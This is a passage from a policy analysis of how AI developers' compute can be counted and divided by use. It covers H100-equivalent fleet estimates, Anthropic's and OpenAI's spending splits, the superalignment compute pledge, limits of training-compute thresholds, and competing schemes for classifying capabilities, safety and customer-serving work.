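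The OECD instead tracks where customers can rent AI chips. It queries cloud providers' public interfaces to see which GPUs they offer in each availability zone, a location with one or more data centres. Each zone gets the rating of its best GPU, so a zone with a single A100 ranks alongside one with 100,000 newer chips. The count leaves out Oracle, CoreWeave and Huawei for now, as well as every company that keeps its chips for itself. OODA Loop's *From Cloud to Country* reports the OECD's finding that the United States and China host nearly half of all AI-ready cloud regions. This figure counts locations, so it doesn't show the two countries' share of the world's compute.

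### From gigawatts to chips

OpenAI has disclosed that its data-centre capacity was 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and an estimated 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) converts the last figure into 1.74 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million.

The conversion starts with the power that a server needs for each of its chips, which is 1,275 watts for an H100. Epoch AI adds 14% for other computing equipment, such as network switches, which brings the total to about 1,450 watts. CoreWeave's disclosures support this figure. In 2024 the company added 197,000 GPUs, nearly all of the H100's generation, and 290 megawatts of power, or 1,472 watts per GPU.

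Newer chips do more work for each watt, so the answer depends on the mix:

| Chip | Watts per chip, with overhead | H100-equivalents per chip | Watts per H100-equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 930 | 0.32 | 2,900 |
| H100 | 1,450 | 1 | 1,450 |
| GB200 | 2,090 | 2.53 | 830 |

OpenAI has not published its mix of chips. Epoch AI assumes that the chips added each year matched what Nvidia was selling, with a short delay for installation.

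Dividing 1.9 gigawatts by 1.74 million gives about 1,090 watts per H100-equivalent. This is between the figures for the H100 and the GB200, as expected for a fleet that contains both. The same power would support 1.3 million H100-equivalents if every chip were an H100 and 2.3 million if every chip were a GB200. An analyst who counted only the H100's own 700-watt rating, and not the rest of the server, would get 2.7 million, which is far too high.

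OpenAI's total also depends on whether the 1.9 gigawatts covers only computing equipment or the whole facility, including cooling. Epoch AI gives a 90% probability that it covers only computing equipment. If it covers the whole facility, OpenAI would have had just over 1 million H100-equivalents.

Spending provides a partly independent check. OpenAI reportedly spent $16.3 billion on cloud compute in 2025, which Epoch AI converts into 1.64 million H100-equivalents at the end of the year. The two methods match less well for the end of 2024, when the estimate from spending is 506,000 and the estimate from power is 384,000. Both methods require estimating how fast OpenAI was growing or what it was buying, so agreement within a third is about as much as one can expect.

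### What the leading developers use

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) concludes that the five developers with the most compute probably used less than half of the world's operating total at the end of 2025. Its later documentation gives these estimates:

| Developer | Median, millions of H100-equivalents | 90% interval | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | Its own power figures |
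| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | Google's chips and a guessed share |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | A rival's estimate of its power |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | Meta's chips and a guessed share |
| SpaceXAI | 0.64 | 0.59–0.79 | Data-centre capacity |

The medians for the five developers add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents, or 38% of the 16 million that would have been running worldwide if installation took three months. If it took six months, the world total would be 12 million, and Google and Meta would also have had fewer chips running. The five developers' share would then be roughly 47%, still slightly less than half. The rest of the world's compute probably went to smaller developers, openly available models, recommendation systems and work in fields such as biology and robotics.

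The share is probably rising. OpenAI's compute roughly quadrupled in 2025, while the world's tripled.

Anthropic's figure deserves particular caution because it rests on an OpenAI memo to investors, which put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts, about three quarters of OpenAI's. The memo may understate Anthropic's compute, since The Decoder's *OpenAI tells investors its infrastructure gives it an edge over Anthropic* describes such a memo as a pitch about OpenAI's lead. However, Anthropic's reported cloud spending in 2025 was only 42% of OpenAI's, which suggests that its capacity was lower than the memo claimed. Cheaper chips or rapid growth late in the year could explain why Anthropic's share was smaller in spending than in capacity.

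### Why Google's and Meta's chips are not their laboratories' chips

Google owned about 5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, of which Epoch AI estimates that 3.4 million were running. Google's finance chief has said that about half of the company's machine-learning compute serves Google Cloud. This split doesn't show DeepMind's share, because both halves include DeepMind's work alongside other uses. Google Cloud runs DeepMind's Gemini models for business customers and also rents chips to outside companies, including Anthropic. The internal half includes DeepMind's research and consumer products as well as advertising, search and other services.

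Epoch AI therefore has to guess DeepMind's share of each half. Its medians are 35% of the cloud half and 57% of the internal half:

0.5 × 35% + 0.5 × 57% = 46%

Multiplying 3.4 million by this share gives the estimate of about 1.6 million, but the share could plausibly be anywhere from 32% to 67%. Even Google's "half" is ambiguous, since it could refer to power, money or computing capacity.

Meta has a similar problem because its recommendation systems, which choose the posts and advertisements users see, also need large AI models. Epoch AI assigns about half of the 1.7 million H100-equivalents that Meta had running to Meta Superintelligence Labs, with a range of 33% to 80%, and calls this estimate "pretty rough". A small amount of rented compute brings the lab's total to about 1 million. Only the companies' own allocation records could narrow these ranges much, since better counts of Google's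 or Meta's chips would hardly change them.

### Counting a chip twice, or too early

When one company rents chips from another, both can reasonably include them in their totals. Colossus 1, which Anthropic rents from SpaceX, has about 280,000 H100-equivalents. By the middle of 2026, SpaceX's two Colossus sites together had about 1.4 million, but no more than about 1.1 million of that was available to SpaceXAI. Adding SpaceX's full fleet to Anthropic's compute would count Colossus 1 twice. Rentals can also form longer chains, as Google rents chips to Anthropic and has agreed to rent 110,000 GPUs from SpaceX starting in October 2026.

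Compute is harder to assign when a cloud company runs a developer's model for the cloud company's own customers. Anthropic pays for this compute and books all the revenue, so Epoch AI includes it in Anthropic's total, where it made up roughly 10% in 2025. Microsoft ran OpenAI's models without charging OpenAI for the compute, so Epoch AI leaves that capacity out of OpenAI's total, though including it could raise the total by up to about 25%. A comparison between the two developers therefore partly reflects their contracts. An overseer could avoid this by listing hosted inference separately for both. Separate figures would also be useful because the developer may have no power to move those chips to research.

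Chips in storage also inflate totals. At the end of 2025, CoreWeave had about 781,000 H100-equivalents running, or about 852,000 including those awaiting installation. In early 2025, overheating racks delayed many of Nvidia's new GB200 systems for months after delivery, so an estimate that assumed an average delay would have overstated how much was running. Epoch AI also counts an installed chip as "used" if a developer has it available, even if it is idle.

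Smuggled chips can end up in the wrong country's total or in two totals at once. Bloomberg, cited in *Diversion and resale*, alleges that Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, while Nvidia found about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. If the missing 50,000 went to China, a total based on sales would still place them in Southeast Asia. As a rough indication of scale, Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* notes that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of matching exports. Nvidia has already counted the smuggled chips as sales, so an analyst who adds them to China's total must subtract them from another owner's.

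## What a total can and cannot show about changes in use

Even an overseer who had solved all of these counting problems and knew a company's total compute exactly would know almost nothing about how the company divided it. If there are n uses, the company can choose the amounts for n − 1 of them, as long as they do not add up to more than the total, and the last use gets the rest. There are about 4.6 million ways to divide 100 whole units among five uses, and a report that gives only the total is consistent with all of them.

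### A flat total and a doubled one

The table shows an invented company over three quarters.

| Use | Quarter 1 | Quarter 2 | Quarter 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| External inference | 40 | 30 | 110 |
| Internal inference for model development | 10 | 30 | 45 |
| Large training runs | 20 | 10 | 15 |
| Experiments | 20 | 25 | 20 |
| Idle | 10 | 5 | 10 |
| Total | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| R&D compute | 50 | 65 | 80 |
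| R&D share of total | 50% | 65% | 40% |

From the first quarter to the second, the company's R&D compute (internal inference, large training runs and experiments together) rises from 50 to 65, while its total compute stays at 100 and large training runs fall by half. Ten of the extra R&D units had been serving customers and five had been idle. An overseer who tracked only the total and large training runs would probably think that the company was slowing down. Knowing how busy the chips were would help only a little, because use rises by 5 units, from 90 to 95, which is a third of the increase in R&D compute.

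According to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026), Anthropic delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns. Such a delay frees chips without changing the size of the fleet, so an overseer would need allocation figures to learn whether the chips went to customers, safety work or other research.

In the third quarter the company's total doubles. R&D's share falls from 65% to 40%, but its amount rises from 65 to 80. The two can move in opposite directions because

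amount = share × total

When the total doubles, R&D's share has to fall by more than half, in this case below 32.5%, before its amount falls at all.

The amount of compute used for R&D is a better guide to how much research the company can do, while R&D's share of the total is a better guide to the company's priorities. Under a rule that limited R&D to half of capacity, the company would be in breach in the second quarter, when R&D used 65 units, but compliant in the third, when it used 80. If a report gives the total and every share, readers can calculate the amounts.

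An overseer who only wants to know R&D compute can calculate it from the total, external inference and idle capacity (100 − 30 − 5 = 65), without seeing all five lines. The company could then keep the split between experiments and large training runs private, which is probably what its rivals would most like to see. This only works if the company has categorized each job correctly, which the next section discusses.

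### What a total does establish

A total sets an upper limit on every use, because no use can be larger than the total. At 40% utilisation, a company's 100,000 H100s perform about 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days. Even at 60%, the top of the usual range for language models, and in the faster 8-bit format, they would perform about 9.2 × 10^26. An overseer can therefore conclude, without records of what the chips did, that the company could not have completed a 10^27 FLOP training run on its own chips in that quarter. The limit depends on the period, since the same chips could complete such a run over two quarters at the higher rate.

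The limit is often loose. Epoch AI estimates that the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025 was probably more than twice what the five leading developers used. An overseer can tighten the limit by establishing a minimum for some other use. If customers' traffic shows that a company with 100 units of compute must use at least 30 to serve them, its R&D compute is at most 70.

A falling total can prove that a use has shrunk, but only after a very large fall. In the example, R&D compute starts at 50, so the total would have to drop below 50 to show on its own that R&D compute had fallen. No increase in the total can prove that R&D compute has grown, because all the new chips might be serving customers or sitting idle.

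Totals are more useful for tracking capacity. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that Broadcom's shipments of TPUs, the AI chips it makes with Google, doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026 to 2 million H100-equivalents. That quarter's shipments exceeded OpenAI's estimated capacity at the end of 2025. When capacity grows this fast, some use or the amount of idle capacity must be growing too, and an overseer has good reason to ask which.

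A total in H100-equivalents can understate growth in what the chips can do. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity to run AI agents, models that carry out multi-step tasks, grew 4.6 times in a year, while its capacity in 8-bit operations grew 2.6 times. A unit of compute could do about 1.8 times as much of this work as a year earlier. If a company kept its total and its allocation fixed while its chips improved at that rate, its internal agents would do almost twice the work.

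### Anthropic's figures for 2025 and 2026

Anthropic's prospectus is probably the best public evidence of a shift in allocation at a leading developer. The company reports its compute bill and its cost of revenue, which is mainly the cost of running Claude for paying customers. Tom's Hardware estimated the rest.

| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute and infrastructure | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion | Filing |
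| Serving paying customers (cost of revenue) | $1.02 billion | $2.38 billion | Filing |
| Free access to Claude, at most | $0.12 billion | $0.64 billion | Press estimate |
| Training, research and internal use, at least | $1.20 billion | $5.93 billion | Press estimate |
| Paid serving as a share of compute, at most | 44% | 27% | Calculated from the filing |

The shares are upper limits because they are calculated as if the whole cost of revenue were compute. If that cost includes anything else, the true shares are lower.

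Spending on serving paying customers rose, but its share of compute spending fell. Of the $6.6 billion increase in compute spending, about $4.7 billion, or 71%, went to training, research and internal use. If the company had kept the split of early 2025, it would have spent about $3.9 billion on serving paying customers in the first half of 2026 instead of $2.4 billion.

The size of the shift depends on whether free users' use counts as external inference. It should, because they are customers even though they pay nothing. Adding the estimate for free access brings external inference to at most 49% of compute in the first half of 2025 and at most 34% a year later, a fall of 15 percentage points instead of 17. The remaining category is also broader than R&D compute, because it combines training with all of Anthropic's internal use of Claude, some of which may be unrelated to building models.

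That merged line may matter a great deal. *Anthropic revised S-1* (Financial Express, 2026) reports that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's codebase in September 2026. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) quotes a new warning in the amended filing that the company may "imminently" meet its own safety policy's definition of progress dramatically accelerated by AI. If so, internal inference is becoming one of the main inputs to Anthropic's research, and an overseer would want to see internal inference reported separately from training, as in the invented company's accounts.

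A company's total can also be a poor guide to its current decisions because it reflects orders placed long before. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic buys most of its capacity 12 to 18 months ahead and records the expense when the capacity becomes available. The dollar total is closer to a measure of capacity than of use, since Anthropic pays for a reserved chip whether or not it is in use. The company can change how it allocates its chips at short notice. It assigns them where they are most productive, according to CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026).

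### Why dollars are not FLOP

A dollar does not always buy the same amount of computing. Anthropic rents or leases four families of chips, from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, under contracts of very different lengths. According to the amended filing, as quoted by Rijo, short-term compute "currently costs significantly more" than comparable compute under long contracts. The filing attributes the third quarter's operating loss mainly to $5.0 billion of short-term compute and a $2.0 billion charge for a donation programme.

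The third quarter shows how large the distortion could be. Anthropic spent $18.8 billion on compute in the first nine months of 2026, as CNN Chile reports, so it spent about $9.9 billion in the third quarter. Its second-quarter revenue and its revenue per compute dollar imply that it spent about $5.6 billion in that quarter. Spending therefore rose by about 77%. The filing does not give the premium for short-term compute. If the premium was 50% and Anthropic bought all its second-quarter compute at the long-term price, the $5.0 billion of short-term compute in the third quarter would have cost about $3.3 billion at that price. The amount of compute would then have grown by only about 47%.

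Prices could also distort the shares. If Anthropic bought the short-term chips to meet customers' demand and charged their cost to serving, serving's share would be larger in dollars than in chip-hours. If it averaged the price over the whole pool, the shares would be unaffected. Anthropic does not disclose how it decides the split, so outsiders cannot tell which it did.

Paid serving fell from 44% of spending in early 2025 to 27% in early 2026, and price differences alone probably don't explain a drop that large. Suppose all chip-hours cost the same in the first period and paid serving used 44% of them in both periods. For serving to make up only 27% of spending in the second period, a chip-hour of serving would have had to cost less than half as much as a chip-hour of anything else. Serving on older or cheaper chips could explain part of that gap, but probably not all of it.

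These figures are provisional because the interim accounts are unaudited and Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) warns that its information is incomplete and may change. They are still a clear improvement on what outsiders had before. Epoch AI's breakdown of Anthropic's spending relied on press reports of the company's "optimistic" projections and could not separate staff costs from other expenses.

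### OpenAI's spending in 2024

In *Most of OpenAI's 2024 compute went to experiments* (2025), Epoch AI estimated how OpenAI had divided about $7 billion of compute spending.

| Use | Spending | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Inference for products | $2 billion | 29% |
| Final training runs | $0.5 billion | 7% |
| Other R&D | $4.5 billion | 64% |

Even a report that separated R&D from inference would not have shown how OpenAI divided its R&D spending. OpenAI could have doubled its spending on final training runs and cut experiments by the same amount, and both figures would have stayed the same. Cancelling every final run would have reduced R&D spending by only a tenth.

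OpenAI does not seem unusual in this. Epoch AI later made a similar estimate for MiniMax, a Chinese developer. Excluding its Hailuo video models, final training runs took about 12% of MiniMax's R&D compute in 2025, with a 90% interval of 6% to 24%. Including Hailuo could change that share considerably, because one version, Hailuo 02, accounted for about 40% of the company's total training compute, and Epoch AI's interval for its cost runs from $5 million to $51 million.

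In 2025, R&D's share of OpenAI's compute spending fell, even though the amount spent on R&D compute rose. The projected $9 billion of R&D compute was about 55% of the $16.3 billion the company reportedly spent on cloud compute, down from 71% in 2024. The two figures for 2025 come from different reports and one is a projection, so the exact share is uncertain. Both OpenAI's and Anthropic's compute spending more than doubled over a year, but the totals don't show that R&D's share fell at OpenAI and rose at Anthropic.

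Serving can also move outside a company's total. If a customer switches from OpenAI's own service to the OpenAI models that Microsoft hosts, OpenAI records less external inference, although the customer may be using the same model just as much. OpenAI now has less reason to welcome such a switch. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI used to receive 20% of the revenue from the models Microsoft hosts, but has received none since the companies renegotiated in April 2026.

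### The pledge of 20% for alignment

OpenAI's best-known promise about allocation shows what can go wrong when a company states a share without an amount. In July 2023, in *Introducing Superalignment*, the company promised "20% of the compute we've secured to date" over four years to a new team that would work on controlling AI systems much more intelligent than people.

OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024. Jan Leike, one of its two leaders, wrote when he resigned that the team had sometimes struggled to get compute. Fortune's 2024 article *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous kind of AI* reported that the team had never received anything close to 20% and that the company had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. Fortune relied on unnamed sources, some of whom may have had grievances. OpenAI had not published how much compute the 20% amounted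 to or how much the team actually used, so outsiders had no figures to check either account against.

It is also unclear how much compute OpenAI had promised. The pledge was for a fifth of the compute "secured to date" in July 2023, so the team's share of OpenAI's total would have shrunk as the company grew. A fifth of OpenAI's data-centre capacity at the end of 2023 was 0.04 gigawatts, or about 2% of its capacity at the end of 2025. The promise was larger if "secured" included capacity that OpenAI had ordered but not yet received. It was smaller if the company meant to spread one year's worth of that fifth over four years, which would be 5% of the 2023 level each year.

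OpenAI could have made the pledge checkable by specifying a number of chip-hours for each year, or a percentage of each year's actual use, and by defining which work counted as alignment research. A broad definition could include much of what its other teams did.

### What a model's training total leaves out

Many rules count the compute that went into one model rather than the compute of a company's whole fleet. This gives overseers a figure for a specific use but leaves out a growing share of what makes models capable.

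When the EU drafted its AI Act, pre-training made up 90% to 99% of the compute used to train a model, according to a joint article by Epoch AI and writers from Google DeepMind's policy newsletter. The total of pre-training and post-training compute was therefore a fairly good indicator of what the model could do. The article argues that the total has become a less reliable indicator as developers have turned to methods that improve capability more per operation or use compute that the total doesn't count.

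Its main example is OpenAI's o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. o1 scored 77% on a test of graduate-level science questions, compared with 48% for GPT-4o, and 95% on hard mathematics problems, compared with 50%. The extra training probably took less than a tenth of GPT-4o's pre-training compute, so a threshold based on the sum of the two would hardly have distinguished the models. The comparison is imperfect because o1 also used more compute on each answer and OpenAI has not confirmed that it built o1 on GPT-4o.

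Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, separates two ways developers can use more inference to get better results. They can let a finished model think for longer about each request, or they can have a model produce long, careful answers inside the company and then train on those answers.

In the first case, the model's training total stays the same however much inference it uses. Ord cites research suggesting that using ten times as much inference on a task can improve performance by the same amount as using 3 to 10 times as much compute in pre-training, though the gains often level off after a few further factors of ten. Suppose a developer trains a model with 5 × 10^25 FLOP, half of the threshold in the 2023 executive order. With ten times the usual inference, it might perform like a model trained with 1.5 × 10^26 to 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which is above the threshold.

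Adding inference compute to the model's total would not solve this. If the model has 200 billion parameters and writes 100,000 tokens on a hard problem, it uses about 2 × (200 × 10^9) × 100,000 = 4 × 10^16 FLOP. That is less than a billionth of its training compute. Someone who needs good answers to only a few dangerous questions would therefore add almost nothing to the total.

A fleet total is more informative if the user wants this performance at scale. Ord points out that if each task takes 100 times as much inference, the same chips can handle only a hundredth as many tasks. A developer with a fixed fleet must then decide who gets the long answers. It could sell them to customers or give them to its own researchers, and the fleet total would be the same either way.

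In Ord's second case, the compute goes into a model, but often indirectly, through another model. OpenAI reportedly trained its model o3 on data from many runs of o1. Some counting rules include the compute for those runs in the new model's total, and others don't count it at all. Ord also warns that this use of compute could leave governments knowing less about the most advanced models, which a company may use internally long before it releases anything. Reward models, which score a model's attempts during reinforcement learning, raise a similar counting problem. Epoch AI's joint article notes that developers may generate millions of responses to build one, and that existing measures leave this compute out.

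More compute in post-training does not always bring a large gain. xAI reportedly used about as much compute for reinforcement learning on Grok 4 as for pre-training. Ord puts the amount at about 10^26 FLOP and writes that performance does not seem to have improved much, though he calls the evidence inconclusive. By contrast, according to the joint article, the score of DeepSeek's R1-Zero on a mathematics competition rose from 10% to 71% with reinforcement learning that used only a fifth as much compute as pre-training. Perhaps the method's first gains take little compute and later ones take much more. Either way, a total that counts every operation equally can suggest a larger or smaller gain than occurred.

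Training totals still have advantages. Developers can estimate them before a run starts, auditors can check them afterwards, and they are comparable between companies. The joint article concludes that they remain useful for choosing which models to examine. It suggests that governments could also regulate whole organisations, which would avoid some disputes about what counts as part of a model. Regulators would then still need to know how an organisation allocates its compute, as the invented company's first two quarters show.

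### Would a tight cap on the total be enough?

If an overseer could hold a company's total compute low enough, how the company allocated it might not matter. Such a cap is attractive because the overseer would not have to sort jobs into categories or judge what they were for, and the company would gain nothing by relabelling research as customer service.

A cap on total compute can keep R&D within the amount the overseer would accept only if the cap is no higher than that amount. Suppose that amount is 50 units. In the first quarter, the invented company uses 50 for R&D and has a total of 100. A cap of 100 would let it double its R&D compute by dropping its customers and using its idle chips. To prevent that through the total alone, the overseer would have to set the cap at 50, and each unit the company then used for customers would leave one less for R&D.

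Anthropic's figures give an idea of how much a cap on total spending could reduce service to customers. Suppose an overseer in early 2026 had wanted to keep the company's spending on training, research and internal use at its level of a year earlier, about $1.2 billion per half-year. A cap on total spending at that level would have covered only half of what Anthropic spent on serving paying customers, even if the company had stopped all research. A limit on R&D alone would not have restricted that service. An overseer who thought the danger grave enough might accept the reduction in service, and would then have little need for allocation figures.

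Anthropic's case suggests that a looser cap could not rely on companies' need for revenue to make them serve customers first. Anthropic told investors that it consistently had less compute than its customers wanted, yet the share it used to serve paying customers fell. It could afford this because investors had supplied so much money. It had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June 2026, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. A company with less money might put its customers first, but the companies that overseers worry about most are generally the best funded.

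A cap on one company's total doesn't cover its partners' chips. If a cloud provider took over serving a developer's customers, the developer could use its entire allowance for research and stay within the cap. The overseer would have to cap the two companies together or require them to report hosted inference.

Finally, a fixed cap becomes less strict as chips and software improve. If the cap counts 8-bit operations, a company can switch to chips that run agents faster for the same number of operations, and so do more internal research without using more of its allowance. The overseer would have to lower the cap regularly to keep it equally strict. Allocation figures would help the overseer decide by how much, because improvements in inference matter more at a company that uses 30 units for internal agents than at one that uses 10.

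## Dividing compute into categories of use

Real jobs are often harder to categorize than those in the invented company's accounts, where each job clearly had one use. For example, an engineer might ask a coding agent to speed up the software that runs the company's models. The job is inference, the company is the user, and the result will help both paying customers and the researchers building the next model. A reporting scheme needs a rule for classifying such jobs.

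### Operation, beneficiary and purpose

A company can sort its jobs by technical operation (training or inference), by beneficiary (customers or the developer) or by purpose (improving capabilities, safety or a product). The table shows the same 100 units of compute sorted in all three ways.

| Job | Units | Operation | Beneficiary | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering customers | 40 | Inference | Customers | Product |
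| Adapting a model to one customer's data | 5 | Training | Customers | Product |
| Coding agents working on the next model | 20 | Inference | Developer | Capabilities |
| Training the next model | 25 | Training | Developer | Capabilities |
| Testing whether models deceive their users | 10 | Inference | Developer | Safety |

This company's compute can be divided by operation, with 70% going to inference; by beneficiary, with 55% benefiting the developer; or by purpose, with 45% going to capabilities, 45% to products and 10% to safety.

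Now suppose the company moves 20 units from answering customers to its coding agents. Both jobs are inference, so the split by operation does not change, but the developer's share rises from 55% to 75%. If the company then stops testing for deception and moves those 10 units to the coding agents too, only the split by purpose changes.

Purpose is therefore the most informative basis, but it is also the hardest to check. Training and inference differ technically, and a company normally knows which requests came from customers, but the purpose of an internal job depends on what the staff intended or what they later did with the result. It makes sense to sort by beneficiary first and ask about purpose only for the developer's own jobs. In the example, this would classify 45 of the 100 units without anyone having to judge their purpose.

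### Three schemes

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 ways to track how much of AI research is now automated and how this affects oversight, one of which is the distribution of a company's compute. Dean and Larsen give categories for VCAD, the audited disclosure described earlier. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) want laws or voluntary commitments to restrict the compute that companies use to improve AI capabilities, and propose a definition of the work that such a restriction would cover.

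| | Chan and colleagues | Dean and Larsen (VCAD) | Westover and Sheffield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aim | Track the automation of AI research | Make allocation public and checkable | Define what a restriction covers |
| Categories | Pre-training, mid-training, post-training, evaluation, experimentation, internal inference, external deployment | Serving customers, safeguard classifiers, capabilities R&D, non-capabilities R&D, idle | Capabilities activities and other work, which includes "narrow safety" and "narrow product development" |
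| Main basis | Operation, with inference divided by beneficiary | Beneficiary, then purpose | Purpose |
| Safety research | No separate category | Non-capabilities R&D, if it does little for capabilities | Outside the restriction, if narrow |

Mid-training comes between pre-training and post-training and usually uses a smaller, more carefully chosen dataset. Safeguard classifiers are models that check customers' use for signs of misuse.

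Chan and colleagues focus on how internal inference compares with external deployment. If a company's internal inference grows from 10 to 20 units while its external inference grows from 40 to 80, the company has probably just become larger. If internal inference instead grows to 30 and external inference stays at 40, its staff are probably handing more of their work to AI. The comparison is only suggestive, because customer demand and pressure from investors also affect the split. More efficient software can distort the comparison too. If engineers halved the compute each internal agent needed, internal inference could fall while the agents did more research.

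The seven categories would not help an overseer track safety research, because Chan and colleagues define AI R&D to include safety and security work. An experiment on controlling dangerous models therefore falls in the same category as an experiment on making them more capable.

VCAD separates the two. Dean and Larsen illustrate it with an invented company before and after it shifts compute away from capabilities research.

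| Use | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Serving customers, with the results used for training | 2% | 1% |
| Safeguard classifiers | 4% | 11% |
| Capabilities R&D | 64% | 19% |
| Non-capabilities R&D | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |
| Total for capabilities (second and fourth rows) | 66% | 20% |

The 1% in the second column is inferred from the 20% total. The share of compute used by safeguard classifiers almost triples, mainly because the company serves more customers. The classifiers check customers' requests, and the share used to serve customers grows about as fast, from 21% to 52%. Compute for safeguards is about a fifth of compute for serving customers in both columns, so the company checks more requests but doesn't check each one much more thoroughly. If it reported safeguards and non-capabilities R&D together as "safety", the combined share would rise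 from 8% to 22%, and about half of that increase would only reflect the extra customers.

### Tests for a definition

Westover and Sheffield set three tests for a definition of capabilities activities. First, substantially restricting the compute that companies use for these activities should substantially slow AI progress. Second, this should remain true when companies change or redescribe their work to avoid the label. Third, the definition should be simple enough that reasonable experts largely agree on how to classify an activity, even if they disagree about how much it improves capabilities.

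A definition based on training alone would do well on the last test but badly on the other two. A company could cut its training runs and use the chips to run agents that search for better algorithms, which would count as inference. A definition based on what researchers say they intend would fail the second test.

Westover and Sheffield point out that a very simple definition, counting everything an AI company does as capabilities work, passes all three tests. They prefer a narrower one because it lets companies use their remaining compute to improve safety and to give outsiders access to models, which spreads both power and information about what the models can do. If the boundary proved too hard to judge, they would consider counting narrow safety work, narrow product development or both as capabilities work.

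For doubtful cases, their rule is that "False-positives are better than false-negatives." They would much rather count some work that doesn't speed up AI progress than leave out work that does. They think the boundaries are too fuzzy for any definition to track each activity's real effect, so some errors are unavoidable, and one kind of error harms a restriction more than the other.

Suppose a company may use at most 50 units of compute for capabilities work. If the overseer wrongly counts a harmless 10-unit job toward this cap, the company has 40 units left for real capabilities work, so the restriction is somewhat stricter than intended. This error can be no larger than the amount of harmless work the company wants to do. If the overseer instead leaves out a 10-unit capabilities job, the company can use 60 units, and it can expand the uncounted job until it uses most of the company's chips,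 because the cap doesn't apply to that job.

Over-counting can discourage safety research. If safety research that slightly improves capabilities counts against the same limit as training a stronger model, a company near its limit has a reason to drop the safety research. The rule also suits a limit better than a report on safety effort, where it would understate the company's safety work.

Westover and Sheffield limit the number of disputes by treating work that needs little compute as negligible. Two experts could disagree about how to classify a project that uses 0.01% of a company's chips, but the answer would not affect any figure in the report.

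### Hard cases

The table applies the schemes to five kinds of job. Chan and colleagues do not classify every case, so some entries in their column are based on the ordinary meaning of their categories. Westover and Sheffield did not classify these jobs themselves, so the last column applies their preference for over-counting.

| Job | Chan and colleagues | Dean and Larsen (VCAD) | Over-counting rule |
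|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts generated during reinforcement learning | Post-training | Internal inference, usually for capabilities | Capabilities |
| Coding agents used by staff | Internal inference | Internal inference, divided by effect | Capabilities, unless clearly narrow safety or product work |
| Customer conversations later used for training | External deployment | Serving customers, but added to the capabilities total | Capabilities |
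| Evaluations | Evaluation | Internal inference, divided by effect | Capabilities, unless clearly narrow safety work |
| Safety research that also improves capability | The stage at which it takes place | Capabilities | Capabilities |

Rollouts, the attempts a model generates during reinforcement learning, use chips in much the same way as ordinary inference. The difference, according to the blog post *What I've been thinking about this weekend* (2026), is that a model learns from rollouts but does no useful work in them, and normally learns nothing from the useful work it does for customers. When compute is divided by purpose, it hardly matters whether rollouts count as training or inference, because rollouts used to make a model more capable are capabilities work either way.

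How a company classifies rollouts can greatly change the figure used to track automation. Suppose a company uses 10 units of compute for its staff's agents, 15 for rollouts and 40 for customers. If rollouts count as post-training, internal inference is 25% of external inference. If they count as internal inference, it is 63%. Doubling the rollouts would then raise the figure to 100%, even if the agents did no more of the staff's work. A company that reports on automation should therefore report compute for rollouts and agents separately.

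Coding agents used by a company's staff are easy to recognise as internal inference, but their purposes vary widely. One agent may improve the training software while another writes a billing page. Dean and Larsen divide internal inference into capabilities and safety, and define safety as whatever has no significant effect on capabilities. Read literally, this definition would put the billing page under safety. Reporting other internal work on a separate line would avoid crediting the company with safety research it had not done.

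Compute used by an agent that improves shared tools is harder to categorize. The work the engineer requested at the start of this section makes customer service cheaper, but it also lets researchers run more experiments on the same chips. The over-counting rule would put this compute under capabilities, and so would Dean and Larsen's definition, which covers compute with any positive effect on capabilities.

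A company may answer a customer and later train a model on the conversation. Dean and Larsen mark the compute behind such conversations as "trained on" and include it in the capabilities total, even if the company paraphrases the text before training on it. This prevents a company from reporting the generation of training data as customer service, but it also means the total can jump when no chips have been reassigned. In the "before" column above, 21% of compute serves customers. If the company began training on half of that traffic, the "trained on" share would rise from 2% to 10.5% and the capabilities total from 66% to 74.5%.

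Showing this compute on its own line lets readers decide whether to include it. A company may decide to use a conversation for training months after reporting its compute, and would then have to correct the earlier report or add the amount to the current one. The problem could grow if training and useful work merge. *What I've been thinking about this weekend* imagines a customer taking on an AI system for a month's work trial, then sending the developer a report card for the system to learn from. The whole month's compute would then count as both serving a customer and training.

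Evaluations are hard to categorize because one test can serve two purposes. A test of whether a model can find weaknesses in software may help a company decide if the model is safe to release, and may also show researchers which of two training methods works better. Chan and colleagues avoid the question by giving evaluations their own category. Under a scheme based on purpose, a workable rule would be to classify a test by who uses the result. If a company tests a finished model to decide whether to release it, the test is safety work. If researchers run the same test every day to choose between versions of a model in training, it is part of making the model more capable.

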